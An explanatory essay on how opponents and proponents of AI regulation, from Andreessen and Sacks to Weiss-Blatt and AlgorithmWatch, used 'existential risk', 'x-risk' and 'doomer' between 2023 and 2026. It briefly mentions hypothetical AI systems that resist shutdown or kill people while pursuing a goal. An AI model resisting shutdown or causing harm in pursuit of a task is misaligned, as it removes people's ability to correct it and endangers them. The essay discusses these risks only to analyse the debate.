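Most of the critics in AI ethics wanted governments to regulate AI more, but from 2023 people who wanted less regulation also attacked the term "existential risk". On 16 October that year Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published a list, beginning with "existential risk", of names for what he considered one long attack on technology.

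In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign". He listed "existential risk" as one of its names, along with eleven others that included "sustainability", "social responsibility", "risk management", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He traced the campaign to "zombie ideas", many derived from Communism. He wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, but he thought the people "captured" by these ideas suffered from a resentment that gave them mistaken values.

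### What the list does

Andreessen treats "existential risk" and "sustainability" as two names for the same campaign, which gives readers who dislike environmental rules for companies a reason to reject warnings about AI before they have heard any. He also attributes the warnings to the resentment of the people who give them, which lets him avoid looking for a weak step in the argument that AI might kill everyone. He does not discuss whether people could lose control of a very capable machine, beyond stating his belief that people will always be the masters of technology.

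The term does not fit the campaign well, because Bostrom defined it in 2002, about four decades after the campaign supposedly began. In the interview *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen said he meant a "suppressive cultural blanket" over the world since the 1960s. He blamed the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians and the executives of big companies. These groups include so many people that it is hard to see what would count as evidence against a campaign.

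Bostrom also shared many of Andreessen's hopes. Andreessen wrote "Our enemy is stagnation", and permanent stagnation is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. Andreessen wanted the population to grow to 50 billion and then spread to other planets, a goal that Bostrom's calculations about future lives would support. Gebru and Torres had grouped the idea of existential risk with Andreessen's techno-optimism, while Andreessen grouped it with Communism and environmentalism. He also put "tech ethics" on his list, so he counted Gebru's field as part of the same campaign as the people she was criticizing.

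Andreessen names Bertrand Russell among the "patron saints" at the end of his manifesto. Russell helped write a 1955 manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

The manifesto's one argument that bears on AI risk is that AI could prevent many deaths, so slowing it down will cause deaths, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder". The argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Even if AI would otherwise prevent every death, and only people now alive count, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about sixteen months. Andreessen is right that delay does harm, but he gives no estimate of the risk to compare with that harm.

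Some reporters thought the list weakened his case. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) praised his point about the lives AI could save, but regretted that he had added "a literal enemies list". According to Fortune (2023), he had spent most of both the manifesto and an essay he wrote that June attacking his ideological opponents.

### "Doomer" in the June essay

In the June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen disputed the danger itself. He wrote "existential risk" once, in passing, and used "doomer" or "doomerism" eight times. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

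In the essay, published on the website of his firm a16z, Andreessen argues that AI will not decide to kill people because it is not alive. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, he says, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. This argument does not answer Bostrom's 2002 case of a machine that kills people while solving a mathematical problem, because that machine needs no wish to live. Andreessen would have to show that a system without a survival instinct cannot pursue a goal in harmful ways.

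Andreessen also objects that the people he calls doomers have no testable hypothesis, and asks how anyone would know that AI was getting into a "danger zone". Researchers have since proposed some answers, such as watching for systems that resist being shut down. But a positive result would show only that a system could cause harm, not that it would cause extinction, which nobody can safely test for directly. Andreessen's own forecast that AI will save the world is also hard to test in advance.

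Andreessen then questions the motives of people who warn about AI, using an economists' story about the American prohibition of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, while bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen thinks some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists, but that the bootleggers usually win. He says large companies obtain rules that keep out competitors, and researchers receive salaries and grants to be "doomers". He also calls "AI risk" a cult with the features of earlier movements that expected the end of the world.

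By the same test, readers should discount Andreessen's optimism, because his firm invests in AI companies. He writes near the end of his essay that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Readers who don't reject his argument because of those investments shouldn't reject the researchers' arguments because of their grants.

In this essay, "doomer" covers far more people than "existential risk" would. Andreessen applies it to people who fear extinction, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect automation to destroy jobs. Unemployment is not an existential risk by any of the usual definitions, but the broader word let him dismiss all three groups at once.

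He also says that people worried about extinction had called their subject "AI safety", but the usual term had recently changed to "AI alignment", which he associates with people worried about social harms. The change frustrated the first group, who now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name he found at least clear. He does not mention mockery by opponents as a reason for the new name.

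### Effective accelerationists

Andreessen's patron saints also include @BasedBeffJezos, the Twitter account of Guillaume Verdon, who was a leading figure in effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Members of the movement want AI developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism and that its members regard AI safety as one of their chief adversaries.

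Effective accelerationists disagree with effective altruists mainly about the size of the danger. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that accelerationists consider the existential risks from AGI very low or nonexistent. Someone who holds that view can still use "existential risk" as a plain description of a danger they don't believe in.

Accelerationists used other words as insults. The writer Molly White, a critic of the movement, says in *Effective obfuscation* that they dismiss people who point out risks as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Her description is second-hand evidence and does not show how often accelerationists used "x-risk" with contempt in their own posts.

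### The Washington fellows

Three days before Andreessen published the manifesto, Politico gave opponents of regulation a different reason to distrust talk of existential risk. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI law, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

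The article also listed close ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. In 2012 he had asked LessWrong readers to help reduce existential risk from AI. Critics feared that people with these ties would push for licences that only large companies could afford. This is Andreessen's bootlegger argument, but these critics were researchers who wanted stricter rules on the AI systems already in use.

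One of them, Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley who studies how AI harms marginalised communities, said that the network's concern with speculative harms was almost a "caricature" of reality. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern "speculative science fiction" that bordered on "fearmongering". He summed up the message as "Terminator, blah blah blah". But he also asked questions that the other side could answer, about how likely the claimed disasters were and what the claims were based on. He argued that Congress might pass only one law on AI before it lost interest.

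Open Philanthropy replied that licences and reporting rules would cost large companies most, because smaller ones were not building dangerous systems. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that his organisation screened applicants for a belief in long-term risks. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but had also welcomed people with other views.

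Other outlets repeated the story in stronger language. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's newsletter on AI, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Some concern about disclosure was justified, but "covertly" is too strong for the fellowship as a whole, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's public website. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called the funders "left-wing", whereas Politico had called them Silicon Valley billionaires. The Daily Caller article still used "existential risk" as an ordinary name for the danger, without mocking it, but readers could now connect the name with rich donors and a political side.

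### "A tainted word"

That December Politico published a second article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, about the culture of the effective altruists who had come to Washington. A biosecurity researcher, who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders, called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult". She said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where she used to work, had pressed staff to describe problems as catastrophic in order to win grants from Open Philanthropy.

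The center answered that its work was "not directed toward existential threats". That may have been an accurate description of its research, but the center still saw a reason to distance itself from the word in public.

Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, is the clearest case of someone giving up a name, though the name was "AI safety" rather than "existential risk". He preferred to say that he worked on "systems safety", because "AI safety" was "a tainted word". Dobbe had first met effective altruists at Berkeley, where he watched their ideas spread with the help of rich donors. He was a critic of the movement and did not want to be mistaken for a member.

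A reporter asked whether effective altruists really believed "this stuff". Samuel Hammond, an economist and an ally of the movement, objected that the phrasing was "sort of dismissive" and asked whether the reporter doubted that pandemics could be bad. He also said that people who accused the movement of distracting lawmakers were "full of it", and compared them with "astroturfed activists", who pretend to have popular support.

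Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the concern without insulting anyone. He said people had once derided the organization's work on pandemics as speculative, and that when COVID arrived it wished it had done more sooner. He accepted that experts disagreed about AI, and asked critics to "weigh the arguments, not dismiss them". His example shows that a speculative danger can turn out to be real, but many don't, and the example doesn't show which kind AI is.

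### The "x-risk" machine

The plainest use of "x-risk" as a term of contempt comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*. In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt in December 2023, she wrote that the success of "AI Doomers" in the media and in politics had revealed "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" behind them. She added that "AI x-risk", backed by effective altruists, had taken over the AI industry, its media coverage and its regulation.

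Dylan Matthews had already used the short form mockingly in 2015, when he wrote of "X-risk obsessives" at an effective altruist conference. He used it for some people he saw as odd, with odd priorities, whereas Weiss-Blatt used it for an organised operation.

To support the phrase, she calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014, and that more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money came from Open Philanthropy. She also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 people from malaria.

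Pinker's comparison is an argument about priorities, and its conclusion depends on how large people judge the danger to be. At his rate of $5,000 per life, the money could have saved 100,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by about one-thousandth of a percentage point would save the same number in expectation. Someone who thinks the money achieved that much can disagree with Pinker without counting any future people, while someone who thinks the risk is zero will agree with him.

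Weiss-Blatt described the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement as two open letters on "existential risk", although neither uses that term in its main text. Their writers chose "profound risks" and "extinction" instead, but that did not stop an opponent from applying the label.

Some Techdirt readers repeated the new phrase with approval. Another reader complained that the site made fun of "doomers" but "never even hinted at their arguments", and asked for an article that set out the existential risks and answered them step by step. This fairly describes what Weiss-Blatt's article left out, as it is mostly about who paid for the warnings and how newspapers spread them.

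Weiss-Blatt's other titles suggest that "x-risk" was only one of several terms she used. Of thirteen listed *AI Panic* articles, four have "panic" in the title, two have "AI Existential Risk" and one has "doomerism". She put "AI Existential Risk" in quotation marks both times.

None of these examples comes from the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed, so they don't show whether the bill's opponents used "x-risk" as an insult. They also don't show whether compounds such as "x-risker" and "x-risk lobby" were common.

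### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. The name echoes "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's phrase for the alliance between the armed forces and weapons makers. Sacks had a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, and had long opposed regulation of the AI industry. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt now put the donors' spending on existential risk at more than $1 billion.

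Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise official policy. To support his claim, he would need to show that Americans became more hostile after the campaigns reached them, and for the reasons the campaigns gave.

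Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, questioned the second point. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "rather than existential risk". That would mean that donors who funded warnings about extinction had not created the public opinion Sacks was complaining about. Adelstein also thought that rich people's belief in a risk was no reason to doubt it.

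A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy answered in a statement to Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "some unprecedented risks". The statement does not contain the word "existential", but this is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was moving away from the word, because it had preferred "global catastrophic risks" since at least 2015.

The conservative press returned to the same donors in late 2025, sometimes without either insult. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the story of the Horizon fellows. Its *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* targeted a fellowship for journalists that Open Philanthropy helped fund. "Pet issue" suggests that concern about the danger is a private enthusiasm of rich people, without addressing whether the danger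 exists.

Sacks's phrase spread to people who write about business. In the spring of 2026, TWiST Ticker, a newsletter for people interested in startups, ran an item titled *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*. It summarized a *Washington Post* report that groups worried about superintelligence had been paying online creators to spread their message. The summary is fairly neutral. The writer put "existential risk" in quotation marks, which may have been a sneer or a way to mark an unfamiliar term.

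The campaign was real. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that ControlAI, one of the groups, had drawn just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid for had drawn 1.6 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said he was trying to close a "massive awareness gap". Paying for videos about AI does not make their content false, though people can object to them as they might to any other advertising.

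Weiss-Blatt also attacked sympathetic films. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (April 2026), she objected that a documentary had treated Eliezer Yudkowsky as the equal of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She described him as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic", which he is, but he had also been writing about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years.

### The same charge from people who want regulation

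That same month AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns against harms from automated systems, published an attack on the term from the opposite side. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, whose executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that AI executives draw attention to disasters that might happen one day so that discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control their machines.

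Kayser-Bril works for an organisation that wants stricter rules on present harms, so he benefits if politicians pay less attention to distant ones. He directs his contempt at the companies' motives and supports it with a history. He found that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning and moments later praised the companies' voluntary rules. She subsequently pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

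This sequence fits his theory but also fits others. ChatGPT was released between his earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech, and it made many people take advanced AI more seriously. A politician who believes in a danger may still weaken a law because companies complain about its cost. He also credits the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not organise it. He thinks executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, and he does not claim to have found a plan.

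Andreessen and Kayser-Bril both say that companies profit from talk of existential risk. Andreessen thinks companies use it to get regulation that hurts their rivals, while Kayser-Bril thinks they use it to avoid regulation of what they already sell. A company could want both, as Raji's worry about licensing suggests. But each accusation needs its own evidence, such as a company's lobbying on a particular law.

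### Which word did the work

The table sets out how these writers and speakers used the two words.

| Speaker and date | "Existential risk" or "x-risk" | "Doomer" |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 essay | Once, in passing | Eight times, counting "doomerism" |
| Andreessen, October 2023 manifesto | First on the list of hostile names | Not used |
| Accelerationists, as White describes them | No insult recorded | Yes, along with "decel" |
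| Weiss-Blatt, December 2023 | The "x-risk" machine | Yes |
| Sacks, November 2025, as Roytburg quotes him | No insult recorded | "Doomer Industrial Complex" |
| TWiST Ticker, 2026 | In quotation marks | In the headline |
| Kayser-Bril, 2026 | Called an industry strategy | Not used |

The main dismissive word seems to have been "doomer". Only Weiss-Blatt plainly turned the short form "x-risk" into an insult, and she used "doomer" beside it. Andreessen and Kayser-Bril attacked the full term, "existential risk", for opposite reasons. These few examples were chosen for their prominence, so they can't show how often either word appeared in speeches or on social media.

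"Doomer" has some advantages as an insult. It suggests that a person is gloomy by temperament, whereas "existential risk" describes a danger and may lead listeners to ask whether it is real. "Doomer" also obscures differences in how confident people are. Torres, in Politico's second article, used it for people who are very confident that AI will annihilate everyone, but many of the people Sacks was attacking think disaster is possible but unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects people to survive, and might still consider that risk far too high.

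### After the summer of 2026

The AI agent incidents and calls for a slower pace in the summer of 2026 might have made the old insults harder to use. The evidence is a single news article, so it shows only what one outlet thought was happening. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn more than 110 million views. Coxon accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%.

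Axios wrote of "extinction" and "p(doom)", but never of "existential risk" or "x-risk". Researchers use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. They too were using the word "doom", which may partly explain why "doomer" stuck to them. Axios said such estimates sounded "utterly foreign to most normal people", who would never board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of disaster.

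Many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a communications blunder, or as "fear marketing" by Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public. Axios rejected this reading because Geoffrey Hinton and others had given similar estimates for years. The marketing charge closely resembles Kayser-Bril's, and people could make it without calling anyone a doomer or mentioning x-risk.
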